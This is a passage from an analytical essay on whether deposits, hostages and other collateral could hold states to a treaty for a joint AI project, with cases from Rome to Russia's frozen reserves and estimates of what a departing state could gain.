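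Lehmann also objects that the deposits would have to be in cryptocurrency. If its value fell sharply, a deposit might no longer deter anyone, so states would have to deposit more to be safe. They might also struggle to buy enough. If each of the nine founders deposited 80 billion dollars, they would need 720 billion dollars' worth, while Lehmann puts the value of all bitcoin at just over 1 trillion. Buying that much would drive up the price, and selling it afterwards would drive the price down.

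The states could avoid most of the volatility by using digital tokens tied to the dollar. But a company or bank has to back such tokens, and it could refuse to redeem them or come under pressure from its government. The states would then be relying on a custodian again, and it is hard to see how they could have a stable currency without one.

Requiring several arbiters to approve each payment would reduce the security risks Lehmann describes, but not eliminate them. Each blockchain account has a private key, a secret number that works like a password but can't be reset. Lehmann warns that a hacker who stole the arbiter's key could send the money to either side, and that if the arbiter lost the key, nobody could report a violation. Reinsberg describes programs that act only when several people have signed. If a payment needed five of seven arbiters' keys, a thief would have to steal five,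 and the system would still work if two were lost.

Errors in the program itself are harder to guard against. In 2016, a hacker exploited such an error to steal about 50 million dollars from a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's community rewrote the record to undo the theft. This recovered the money but also showed that a determined enough group could reverse a supposedly automatic payment. A powerful state facing the loss of its deposit might try to arrange a similar reversal.

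Lehmann's objection that everyone could see the deposits matters less. Members would probably want proof that the others had paid, as Lehmann acknowledges, and some blockchains restrict who can read them.

The main advantage Lehmann grants smart treaties is that they put money outside any country's jurisdiction. This could help a state that feared seizure by the custodian's government. But the members would still need the tribunal, and an ordinary custodian could also follow a rule that five of its seven members must sign before any money moves.

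## What happened when states pledged people and territory?

Ancient and medieval rulers had no neutral bank to hold a deposit, so they usually gave collateral to the other side. For centuries they gave people, and later they gave land.

### Hostages in Rome

Rome took hostages to secure truces, peace treaties and surrenders. *Hostages and Hostage-Taking in the Roman Empire* (Allen, 2011) reports that Rome detained hundreds of foreigners this way as it expanded, most of them adolescents. They came from leading families, and Rome often chose them itself. According to *Hostages of Rome* (Thijs, 2016), the senators of Arretium, an Italian city, asked in 208 BC for two days to consider a demand for hostages. The Roman commander threatened to take all their children, and 120 of the children left for Rome the next day.

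The threat often failed to keep the peace, but ancient writers seldom mention severe punishment of the hostages. Walker's *The Termination of Hostageship* (1980) examined the revolts of states that had given hostages to Rome. The ancient sources refer to the hostages' plight in only five of these revolts and record their fate in three. In one, a Roman commander imprisoned a hundred Iberian horsemen. In another, Rome kept 300 Carthaginians in honourable custody for life. In the third, Sertorius, a Roman general in exile, killed some of the Iberian nobles' sons he was educating and sold others into slavery. Thijs objects that the horsemen weren't formal hostages and that Sertorius wasn't typical.

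There are too few cases to calculate a success rate, and those we have survive because somebody found them remarkable. Walker found no explicit account of Rome or any other state returning hostages on schedule because the giver had kept its word, although this must have happened often. The record therefore omits most of the successes. It also omits what happened to the hostages after most of the failures.

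A state holding hostages could have good reasons to spare them. Killing them caused resentment and left the holder with nothing to threaten in the next negotiation. Sometimes releasing them was better. Rome sent the son of Philip V of Macedon home in 191 BC to reward Philip for his help in a war. It also held a prince with a claim to the throne of the Seleucid king Antiochus IV, who had more to fear from the prince's release than from his death.

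The long use of hostages doesn't prove that they were effective, because Rome wanted them for other reasons too. Thijs argues that they showed the giver's good faith and brought prestige to the general who obtained them. Generals displayed them in their triumphal processions.

A state that holds hostages can raise its demands, as Rome did with Carthage. In 149 BC, hoping to avoid a war, Carthage gave Rome 300 hostages without fixed conditions for their return. Rome then demanded Carthage's weapons and, once it had them, ordered the citizens to abandon the city and settle inland. They refused, and Rome destroyed Carthage three years later.

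A third party could also capture hostages from the state holding them. Carthage kept hostages from several Iberian tribes at Cartagena, which the Roman general Scipio captured in 209 BC. He freed the hostages once their tribes had renounced Carthage and agreed to support Rome. Another state could seize a custodian's vault in the same way.

The closest ancient parallel to a joint project is an alliance of Italian cities preparing to resist Rome in 91 BC. The cities exchanged hostages to guarantee one another's loyalty, as Walker describes in *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*. A Roman magistrate learned of the exchange and threatened the city of Asculum, whose inhabitants killed him and every other Roman there, setting off the Social War between Rome and its allies. The cities were already close to revolt, so the hostages were hardly the only cause of the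 war, but the exchange had alarmed Rome, which was outside the alliance.

### Hostages in medieval Europe

Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, emphasises that medieval hostages were handed over by agreement rather than seized. They guaranteed treaties, surrenders and debts. In principle the guarantee rested on a threat to the hostage's life, but Kosto finds that people often broke their agreements and holders rarely executed the hostages.

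It is hard to put a number on "rarely". The history blogger Beach Combing (2012), in *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times*, reports that Kosto found only about thirty killings "from 1500", but doesn't explain what the 1,500 are. If they are recorded cases of hostageship, holders killed hostages in about 2 per cent of them. But those cases would include all the ones in which the giver kept its promise and the holder had no reason to hurt anyone. The strength of the threat depends on how often hostages suffered after a broken promise, which corresponds to q in the earlier model, the chance that a defector loses its deposit. That figure must be higher than 2 per cent, but nobody seems to have calculated it.

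Even when a hostage was not executed, his family could lose him for decades. Jean d'Angoulême, a French count, went to England as a hostage under a treaty of 1412 and stayed for thirty-three years, according to *A haunting figure* (Herrmann and Palmieri, 2005).

Holders who did use violence usually had a purpose. *The State of Play* (Bennett and Weikert, 2016) cites the Danish prince Cnut, who mutilated hostages the English had given his father, as a lasting reminder of the penalty for breaking an oath. In Ireland, Diarmait of Leinster gave his son to Ruadri of Connacht and then rebelled. Beach Combing relates that Ruadri warned Diarmait he was risking the boy's life, and sent him his son's head when he rebelled again. Diarmait had good reason to believe the threat by then, but he evidently thought the rebellion was worth the risk.

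Rulers worried about being given hostages the other side could spare, as King John of England did when he took a great many from his barons. He had less reason to worry about William I of Scotland, who handed over two of his daughters, Margaret and Isabella, in 1209. John showed the princesses off at court as a sign of his power over their father.

### John Marshal and King Stephen

John Marshal was an English baron who supported the Empress Matilda in her war with King Stephen for the crown. In about 1152, Stephen attacked a castle that John's men were holding at Newbury. They drove off the attack, so Stephen blockaded the castle, and they asked for a truce to consult John. According to Berkshire History's *The Siege of 'Newbury Castle'*, Stephen allowed them one day, and when John asked for more time to consult Matilda, Stephen agreed on condition that John gave him a son as a hostage.

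John sent his son William, who was about five, as a hostage. The castle was supposed to surrender if no help arrived, but John used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John is said to have replied that he still had the hammers and anvils to forge better sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill William, who eventually returned to his family.

The arrangement seems to have failed because John valued the hostage less than Stephen had supposed and Stephen was unwilling to carry out his threat. These two causes are hard to tell apart, because a father who loved his son but was sure that Stephen would never hurt him would have behaved the same way as a father who didn't care. If John thought there was one chance in twenty that Stephen would kill William, the threat was only a twentieth as strong as it looked. John's remark about hammers and anvils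 could have been a bluff to make the boy seem worthless.

He may never have made the speech. The story comes from a biography of William, who became the most famous knight of his time and regent of England, written more than seventy years after the siege. The novelist Chadwick argues in *Anvils and Hammers* against taking the speech at face value, and she notes in *Finding Newbury Castle* that the same biography is the only source to mention a castle at Newbury. The episode is useful as an illustration, but it is poor evidence of how fathers usually behaved.

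Friedman suggests that Stephen would have done better to be the kind of man who carried out such threats even when he had nothing to gain, because John might then have kept his word. A treaty can achieve some of that credibility without a cruel king by requiring a custodian to surrender a deposit after a tribunal's ruling. The custodian can do so without overcoming any scruples or killing anyone.

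The other members could still overvalue the hostage. A government might deposit chips that cost it 80 billion dollars, knowing that its own engineers were about to make them obsolete. The other members would think they held 80 billion dollars in security, when the government cared little about losing the chips. Gold or foreign currency would be harder to misjudge, although a very rich government might still care less about losing it than the others assumed.

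### Why European states stopped giving hostages

The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 relied on the written charter and a council of twenty-five barons, rather than hostages, to hold him to his word. John soon broke it, and European rulers continued to use hostages for another five centuries.

Britain gave hostages to France as late as 1748, under the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, which ended the War of the Austrian Succession. Britain had captured Cape Breton, an island off the Canadian coast, and promised to return it. But France was due to give up its conquests in the Low Countries long before anyone in Paris could know whether the British had left the island. Britain therefore sent two noblemen, the Earl of Sussex and Lord Cathcart, to stay in France until there was an "authentick Account" of the island's return, as the treaty text published by America's Best History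 puts it. They lived in Paris on their word of honour and went home after Britain handed over the island's fortress of Louisbourg in July 1749.

This was a modest success. The promise was specific, everyone could tell whether Britain had kept it, and the hostages were needed for less than a year. Britain also had little to gain from keeping the island if that meant another war, so it might well have returned it without giving hostages.

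Herrmann and Palmieri trace the decline of the custom to the rise of the nation state. A king's son could stand for his country while people thought sovereignty belonged to a few individuals. Once they thought it belonged to all citizens, no one person was worth so much more than the rest. Wars also became more extreme after the French Revolution, which made a courteous exchange of noblemen seem out of place. In 1863, the code of conduct that the lawyer Francis Lieber wrote for the Union army in the American Civil War described hostages as rare. A few cases continued in the colonies. In 1861, for example, West African leaders gave France four of their sons to secure a peace treaty. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 prohibited taking hostages.

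This explanation is plausible, but it is a broad interpretation that the historians could not test. By the nineteenth century, victorious states also had the alternative of occupying part of the defeated state until it fulfilled the peace terms.

### Two occupations

Germany occupied part of France after defeating it in 1871, and the Allies occupied part of Germany after 1919. Both occupations secured payment of an indemnity, but France and Germany had switched roles. This makes the two cases worth comparing, though two famous cases can't show how often such pledges succeed.

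| | German occupation of France | Allied occupation of the Rhineland |
|---|---|---|
| Sum demanded | 5 billion francs | 132 billion gold marks, set in 1921 |
| Deadline for payment | March 1874 | Decades, under several successive plans |
| Terms of evacuation | In stages, as France paid | In stages after 5, 10 and 15 years if Germany complied; sooner if it had met all its obligations |
| End of occupation | September 1873 | June 1930 |
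| Amount paid | All of it, about six months early | About 20 billion gold marks |

The French debt equaled about a quarter of a year's national output. German troops withdrew from more of the country after each large payment, until they held only a few eastern departments and the fortress of Belfort as security for the last 3 billion francs. France also had to pay interest and the cost of feeding the troops, so delay was expensive. The French government raised the money with two very large loans, and investors in the second offered many times what it asked for. Germany also annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, but it intended to keep them whatever France did, so losing them gave France no reason to pay.

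In the Rhineland, the Allies tied evacuation mainly to set dates. Germany could end the occupation early by fulfilling the whole treaty, but it had little hope of paying 132 billion marks within fifteen years. Making a single payment therefore didn't get any particular town evacuated sooner.

The Allies also disagreed about enforcement. When Germany fell behind on deliveries of timber and coal, France and Belgium took a further pledge by occupying the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, in January 1923. Britain opposed the occupation. German workers went on strike with their government's support, which helped destroy the German currency and made payment even harder. A new plan reduced the yearly payments in 1924, and the troops left the Ruhr the following year.

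The Allies left the last zone of the Rhineland in 1930, nearly five years early, after Germany accepted another reparations plan with payments due until 1988. Germany suspended payments in 1931, and a conference in 1932 effectively cancelled them. The treaty had allowed the Allies to reoccupy the Rhineland if Germany refused to pay, but they didn't. They also took no military action in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the region, which the treaty required Germany to keep demilitarised.

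The Allies had returned their security while most of the debt was still unpaid, and taking it back would have risked war. A refunding club has a similar problem if it returns deposits steadily while the gain from leaving keeps growing. The French case suggests that gradual refunds can work well when each one depends on a payment that the debtor can afford and the creditor can count. But the two debts differed so much in size that the terms of evacuation may explain only a small part of the difference in outcomes.

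Victors imposed both occupations, as Rome had imposed most of its demands for hostages. These cases offer some evidence on whether the threat of losing a pledge influences a state that has already given it. They offer very little on whether equal, sovereign governments would volunteer one, and they can't show whether a willing giver is more reliable, since the losers had no real choice.

### Cities as hostages

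In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described the balance of nuclear terror as an exchange of all conceivable hostages. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities, even after suffering an attack. Neither had to send hostages abroad, because missiles could reach both populations at home.

Cities held hostage in this way need no custodian. The giver still lives in them and uses them, so it gives up little while the pledge lasts, and the holder can't profit by seizing them. Nobody has to return anything when the danger passes. Because both sides are exposed, the arrangement resembles Williamson's reciprocal hostages, except that each side's forces threaten the other with destruction instead of lost trade.

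The cities are hostages only while they remain vulnerable. Schelling therefore thought weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles were more dangerous to the balance than weapons that could hit only cities, because an attacker that disarmed its enemy would free its own population from the threat. In 1972, the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited defences against ballistic missiles and so in effect kept their own people exposed. The United States withdrew from it in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

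King Stephen's difficulty reappears on a much larger scale. A government that had lost its cities would gain nothing by killing millions of people in return, so its enemy might doubt that it would retaliate. Schelling answered that a threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out, as long as a crisis creates some risk that events will get out of control. But that same risk means the cities could be destroyed by accident when neither side had broken its word, and no tribunal could restore them.

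The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, which is consistent with Schelling's theory. But there was only one Cold War, so historians can't test what difference the missiles made.

Even if the threat prevented a nuclear attack, it would be far too large to enforce most promises. No one would believe that a government would destroy a city because its partner had copied an AI model. A closer equivalent in a joint AI project would be the kill switches in Forethought's plan, which would let every founder disable data centres on another founder's territory. The data centres could serve as hostages without being moved abroad, and switching them off would kill nobody. They would no longer work as hostages if a member secretly built a replacement that the others couldn't reach.

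## What happened when states' money was at stake?

### The European Union's deposits

A country that uses the euro can harm the others by borrowing too much, because they may have to rescue it. Euro countries have therefore promised to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. Since December 2011, *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) has backed this promise with deposits, which a government must lodge with the European Commission, the EU's executive.

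| Stage | When a government has to pay | Amount | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit with interest | It strays significantly from its agreed budget path and doesn't correct course | 0.2% of GDP | It gets the deposit back with interest if it corrects course |
| Deposit without interest | Its deficit becomes excessive after it has lodged the deposit above, or its breach is particularly serious | 0.2% of GDP | It gets the deposit back if it corrects the deficit; otherwise the money counts towards a fine |
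| Fine | It takes no effective action to reduce the deficit | 0.2% of GDP | The euro countries' rescue fund keeps it |

The Commission recommends each step to the Council of national ministers. The recommendation takes effect unless a large majority of the ministers votes against it within ten days, which makes it harder for them to protect one another. *Regulation (EU) No 1174/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) provides for similar deposits, of 0.1 per cent of GDP, to discourage wider economic imbalances such as property bubbles.

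No government appears ever to have paid any of these deposits, partly because the EU demands one only after a government has broken the rules. The EU then has to collect it from the offender, as it would a fine.

The EU had already tried something similar in its original rules of 1997, under which a government with an excessive deficit would lodge an interest-free deposit. This would normally become a fine after two years. France and Germany both broke the 3 per cent limit in the early 2000s. In November 2003, before either had to pay anything, the finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them.

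### Two fines of zero

Spain and Portugal came closest to paying a fine. On 12 July 2016, the Council found that neither had taken effective action to reduce its deficit. *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2017) confirms that Spain's fine should in principle have been 0.2 per cent of GDP, or about 2.2 billion euros. Portugal's would have been 359 million euros. The Council held no deposit from either country because their excessive deficits dated from 2009, before the new deposits existed.

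The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) explains that the Council's finding legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine. But the rules allowed the Commission to recommend cancelling it if the government gave good reasons. Both governments asked for leniency, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The Council agreed on 8 August. The voting rule meant to stop ministers from blocking penalties made no difference, because the Commission had recommended no penalty.

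The motives for waiving Spain's fine were largely political. Expatica's *EU officially lets Spain off the hook for missed deficit targets fine* reports that governments feared a backlash in countries already angry about austerity, only weeks after Britain had voted to leave the EU. France and Italy argued for leniency, and France was itself over the deficit limit. Others worried that the rules would lose credibility. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, said that a rigid approach would be "counterproductive and punitive", according to EU Reporter.

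He may have been right. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2 per cent of GDP in 2016, and the Council closed the case with *Council Decision (EU) 2017/1225* (2017). But a government that saw what happened in 2016 would have had little reason to fear a fine.

The fines would have been weak deterrents even if the Council had imposed them. To cut its deficit by 1 per cent of GDP, a government has to find five times the amount of the fine every year. The deposits would have hurt even less. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a deposit of 359 million euros would have cost Portugal about 11 million euros a year in interest.

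The EU has used the same regulation to punish governments for false statistics. The maximum fine is again 0.2 per cent of GDP, according to EU Monitor's *Verordening 2011/1173*. In 2015, the Council fined Spain 18.9 million euros because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, and in 2018 it fined Austria 26.8 million over figures from Salzburg. Spain's fine was less than a hundredth of the maximum, but Spain had to pay it. False figures are harder to excuse than a missed deficit target, which a government can blame on a recession. The members of a joint AI project might also find it easier to punish a false declaration about chips than a failure to supply enough of them.

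A reform in 2024 made the fines for excessive deficits smaller but repeatable. The Council can now fine a government up to 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months until it takes effective action. At the maximum rate, Portugal's fines would have taken two years to reach the 359 million euros it avoided paying in 2016. The Commission had argued that governments would be more willing to impose smaller fines. The reform also repealed the budget procedure that could lead to the first deposit, but left the regulation on deposits in force.

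### Finland's security for the Greek rescue

Some governments have demanded collateral before lending to other governments. In 2011, many Finns opposed lending more money to Greece, and Finland's government made its share of a second bailout conditional on collateral.

Greece and Finland reached a deal in August. Greek Reporter's *Greece confirms deal with Finland on collateral for aid* (2011) reports that Greece would deposit cash with the Finnish state, which would invest it, and that Finland would have no claim on Greek property. Other euro countries said the deal threatened the whole rescue. Finland dropped the deal within two weeks, as EUobserver's *Finland abandons Greek collateral deal under German pressure* recounts.

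Finland got a new deal in October, on terms so strict that no other country would want to copy it, according to The Irish Times' *Finland secures revised deal*. One term required Finland to pay its capital into the euro countries' new rescue fund all at once instead of in instalments.

Keep Talking Greece (2013), citing Bloomberg, reports that Greek banks provided Finland's collateral by transferring about 880 million euros of Greek government bonds to a trustee. The trustee sold them and bought long-term bonds issued by the five euro countries with the best credit ratings. The collateral covered 40 per cent of Finland's share of the rescue, which was about 2.2 billion euros. Selling the Greek bonds was essential because they would have lost most of their value in the event Finland wanted protection against.

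Finland demanded similar security when the euro countries rescued Spain's banks in 2012. Under the terms set out in Finland Abroad's *Main features of the Finnish collateral*, a fund financed by Spanish banks put collateral worth 40 per cent of Finland's exposure into an escrow account before Spain could draw any of the rescue money.

These arrangements protected Finland more than they put pressure on the borrowers. Greece was receiving more than 100 billion euros, so losing another 880 million would hardly have decided whether it defaulted. The collateral mattered mainly because it allowed Finland's government to support the rescue. Finland could get it only because the other lenders did without it. If every lender had demanded 40 per cent, Greece would have had to hand back two fifths of what it was borrowing.

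Repayments on the Greek loans run for decades, and Finland doesn't appear to have claimed the collateral. The lenders showed some restraint in 2015, when Greece missed a payment to the International Monetary Fund. The missed payment gave the euro countries' rescue fund the right to demand early repayment of its own loans, and the fund reserved that right but didn't use it.

### Italy's gold

Italy gave much stronger security for a loan from West Germany in the 1970s. The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, lent it $2 billion and took gold as collateral. Higher oil prices had left Italy short of foreign currency. In June 1974, staff at the US Federal Reserve estimated that Italy was spending roughly $1 billion a month to support its currency.

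The best available accounts of Italy's gold pledge are secondary and give different dates. *Italy May Have Over 1,000 Tonnes of Gold*, published by the gold dealer Mint State Gold, says Italy pledged 522 tonnes in September 1974. A report carried by MTV Lebanon says it pledged 41,300 ingots in 1976. At the usual 12.5 kilograms each, those ingots would weigh 516 tonnes, so both accounts probably describe the same gold. The two central banks may have renewed the loan, since Manly's *From Gold Trains to Gold Loans* refers to more than one loan.

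The pledge valued the gold at about $119 an ounce, but the market price in September 1974 was around $150. Italy would therefore have lost about $2.5 billion of gold by failing to repay $2 billion. The gold stayed in a vault in New York throughout, so Italy didn't have to trust West Germany with it. By the end of the decade Italy had repaid the money and recovered full control of its gold.

This is close to how a deposit should work in theory. The collateral was worth more than Italy could gain by defaulting, it was in a third country, and anyone could tell whether Italy had paid. Pledging the gold cost Italy little, because it would have earned no interest anyway. Italy may also value its gold above the market price, since it has refused to sell any during economic crises, including the one in 2008.

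Italy might have repaid without the pledge, since it depended on West Germany as a trading partner and fellow member of the European Community. Choosing the right amount of collateral was also much easier for a loan than it would be for an AI project. The most Italy could default on was the $2 billion it had borrowed, plus interest, and both sides knew that figure when they signed.

### Russia's reserves

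Like many countries, Russia kept much of its central bank's foreign currency reserves abroad so that it could make payments and support its own currency in a crisis. It never posted these reserves as a bond, but after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and the G7 countries froze about 260 billion euros of them. Around 210 billion euros are in the EU, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026). Most of that is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

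Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that it held 202 billion euros of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of June, out of a balance sheet of 241 billion. The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 185 billion, probably because Euroclear's total includes the assets of private Russian owners.

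Russia probably didn't expect to lose access to so much. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody who had tried to predict the sanctions could have imagined the freeze. He had a motive to portray it as outrageous, but his government's behaviour supports his claim. Russia left about half its reserves where they could be frozen, although it could have moved some of them before the invasion. Western governments had not frozen its reserves when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and in early 2022 they had threatened severe sanctions without clearly including a freeze on reserves.

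Other evidence suggests that Russia saw some danger. After the United States imposed new sanctions in 2018, the Bank of Russia moved much of its money out of dollars and into euros, Chinese yuan and gold. It seems to have prepared for a freeze by the United States alone, but not for one that the Europeans joined.

### Why freezing was easier than confiscation

A freeze forbids Euroclear to pay out the assets but leaves Russia as their owner, while confiscation would give them to somebody else. The difference matters because international law protects the property of foreign states, and especially of their central banks. A 2004 UN convention generally bars courts from seizing central bank property to satisfy a claim. It is not yet in force, but lawyers often use it as a guide.

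Lawyers disagree about whether this immunity also restrains governments that act without a court. Even if it doesn't, a government needs some justification for withholding another state's property. The usual one is the law of countermeasures, which allows a state to suspend its own obligations in order to press an offender to obey the law. Countermeasures should be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, so a freeze qualifies much more easily than confiscation. Lawyers also dispute whether countries other than Ukraine, the victim of the invasion, may take countermeasures.

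Firestone (2026), in the opinion piece *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, argues that governments can legally take the money only by transferring it as a payment towards the reparations Russia owes Ukraine. He distinguishes Russia's own assets from the cash that the sanctions have generated, which in his view doesn't belong to Russia.

The EU has made a similar distinction between Russia's assets and the profit they earn. As Russia's bonds matured, Euroclear had to keep the proceeds, and it invested them. Interfax (2026) reports that Euroclear earned interest of 821 million euros from Russian assets in 2022, 4.4 billion in 2023, 6.9 billion in 2024 and 5 billion in 2025. It earned another 3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mamaev (2026), in *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*. The total is nearly 21 billion. The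 EU takes a large part of the profit to support Ukraine but has not taken the underlying assets. It had received about 8 billion by the end of July 2026.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed to go further. Its main idea was to borrow the cash that had built up at Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission unveils two solutions to support Ukraine’s financing needs in 2026-2027* calls this a "Reparations Loan". Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its legal claim on Euroclear, so the Commission could say it was not confiscating anything.

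Belgium objected because it would bear much of the risk. If the sanctions ended before Russia paid any reparations, Euroclear would owe Russia the money at once, but Ukraine would not have to repay it. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026), the Belgian government also feared that Russia could win substantial compensation. It doubted that other EU countries would share the cost.

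On 18 December, EU leaders decided to borrow 90 billion euros on the financial markets instead. According to a document from the Council of the EU, 25 of the 27 member states agreed to keep Russia's assets frozen until Ukraine had received reparations. The EU also reserved the right to use the assets to repay the loan.

Until that month, the EU had to renew the freeze every six months by a unanimous vote, so any one government could have released the money. The EU then made the freeze indefinite, under a procedure that did not require unanimity. If an AI treaty let the custodian keep a deposit only if all the other members regularly agreed, a defector could likewise recover its money by winning over only one of them.

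### The dispute in 2026

The Bank of Russia sued Euroclear in Moscow for about 200 billion euros, more than twenty times Euroclear's core capital of about 9.2 billion. The court ruled for the Bank of Russia on 15 May 2026, and Euroclear lost an appeal on 16 July. Euroclear rejects the court's jurisdiction, and the judgment isn't recognised under EU law, but the Bank of Russia could try to enforce it in countries outside the EU.

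On 23 July, the EU changed its sanctions rules so that European courts can forbid claimants to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU. Kommersant's *Echos* (2026) reports that the Bank of Russia suspects Euroclear of colluding with EU institutions over the change. The bank has asked a court in Brussels to seize Euroclear's documents.

In August, four member states urged the EU to reconsider using the assets. In September, the Commission was considering a separate entity to hold about 200 billion euros of them, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026). Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, told his parliament in October that he was certain the Commission would not propose using the assets.

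Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November that moving the frozen Russian assets elsewhere could bankrupt the company, as Vedomosti's *Урбен* (2026) reports. Euroclear might then still owe Russia the money without holding the assets to pay it. In July, the rating agency Fitch had judged that the legal and financial risks to Euroclear from the assets were remote over the next 12 to 18 months.

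On 18 November, the Commission proposed lending Ukraine another 45 billion euros for 2027. EU leaders met on 27 November but failed to agree on the loan after 14 hours of talks (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*). They still hoped for a deal in mid-December. Nearly five years after the invasion, nobody has confiscated Russia's reserves in the EU or returned them.

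A treaty deposit could avoid much of the legal difficulty. The UN convention allows courts to seize state property if the state has expressly consented or has set the property aside to satisfy the claim. Members of an AI project could waive immunity in the treaty for one named account and keep that account separate from their other reserves. A bank that paid out a forfeited deposit might be sued in the defector's courts for more than the bank was worth, so the remaining members would probably also have to promise to cover its losses.

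### Do large sums deter a determined state?

On one reading, Russia's case is discouraging for any deposit scheme. Russia lost access to 260 billion euros and went on fighting for years. If losing that much didn't change its behaviour, a deposit of 80 or even 500 billion dollars might not stop a government determined to leave an AI project.

But when Russia decided to invade, it didn't know that it would lose the money. Deterrence depends on the loss a government expects at that moment. If Russia's leaders thought there was a one in ten chance of a freeze, they would have expected to lose 26 billion euros on average, and they may have thought the chance was much smaller. They could also hope to get the money back in a later settlement. A government that had signed a treaty and handed over a deposit would know how much it stood to lose and why.

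Russia's conduct after the freeze is not a good test either. A hostage restrains its giver only if good behaviour will bring it back. The EU says it will keep the assets frozen until Russia pays reparations. In February 2025 an assessment led by the World Bank put the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion, while the frozen reserves were worth about $300 billion. Russia would be unlikely to recover much of the money by ending the war, so the freeze gave it little reason to end it.

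The second reading is more convincing, but it doesn't show that an agreed penalty would have worked. Russia's military spending in 2024 was about $149 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Two years of spending at that rate would roughly equal the frozen reserves, and the war has also killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of Russian soldiers. A government that accepts spending and casualties on this scale might have invaded even if it had been certain of losing its reserves. But Russia seems to have expected a quick victory in 2022, and a certain loss of $300 billion would have been a stronger reason not to start a short, inexpensive war than not to start the one it got.

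A government that breaks a promise can thus gain things that are hard to express in money, such as territory, security or its leaders' survival in office. Italy's gold was enough to secure its loan because Italy could gain only the $2 billion it had borrowed by defaulting. The members of an AI project would need to know whether a government would expect to gain mainly money by leaving, as it would from defaulting on a loan, or things that are harder to value, as it would from winning a war.

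## What could a state gain by leaving with advanced AI?

### What a departing state would take and lose

A deposit in a joint AI project must exceed what a member could gain by leaving (T − R). The members would have to estimate that gain, because it depends on technology that nobody has built yet. In the case of Italy's loan from West Germany, both states knew how much Italy could gain by defaulting.

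A departing state could copy the model's weights, take home researchers who know how the project trained it, and seize the data centres on its own soil. Each is worth much less without the others. The weights need advanced chips to run on, foreign researchers might refuse to come, and the data centres would be useless if the other members had already switched them off.

The weights would also go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a 2026 paper by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, the remaining members could match the copied model after two years with about a ninth of the computing power. The researchers would keep their value for longer because they could go on improving the model. But they would need a great many chips, since AI companies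 often test new methods in many small training runs before using the successful ones in a large run.

A state that left with a copy of the project's model would give up its partners' chips, data and money, along with every model they built afterwards. It could have used the copied model as a member too. Suppose the project's AI adds $200 billion a year to Japan's economy. If Japan leaves with a copy, it still gets the $200 billion in the first year, and perhaps another $20 billion from selling access to the model. But if it has to spend $40 billion on computing power that its partners used to provide, it ends up $20 billion worse off than if it had stayed, even though AI is worth $200 billion a year to it.

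A state gains by leaving only if membership was holding it back. It might want to release a model that the other members had voted to delay, or use a model for weapons that the treaty prohibited. It might also want to get ahead of its former partners, but this is hard to do by copying the model, because they would still have it too. Seizing the project's data centres would help more. Under Forethought's plan, half of these would be in the United States, which could then leave with a working model and halve its partners' computing power.

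### How much could AI add to an economy?

So far, AI has added little to measured output, even in the United States. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Companies spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and their computers, but they import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 per cent.

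These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not what people achieve with it. Furman sees some signs that AI is making the economy more productive but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on productivity, and think most of the recent rise in American productivity growth began before generative AI spread.

Forecasts of AI's economic benefits differ enormously. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives one of the lowest, an increase in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) of no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the increase in GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade. A model worth taking from a joint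 project would presumably be much more capable than the tools behind these estimates, so they probably understate what a state could gain by leaving with a copy.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several other forecasts. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption of AI could raise world GDP by 7 per cent over ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30 per cent or more a year by the end of the 2020s.

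Much of this disagreement concerns what happens when AI does some jobs extremely well and others badly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential, so the tasks that machines can't do hold back everything else. If AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

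where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for, and σ measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others. Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent.

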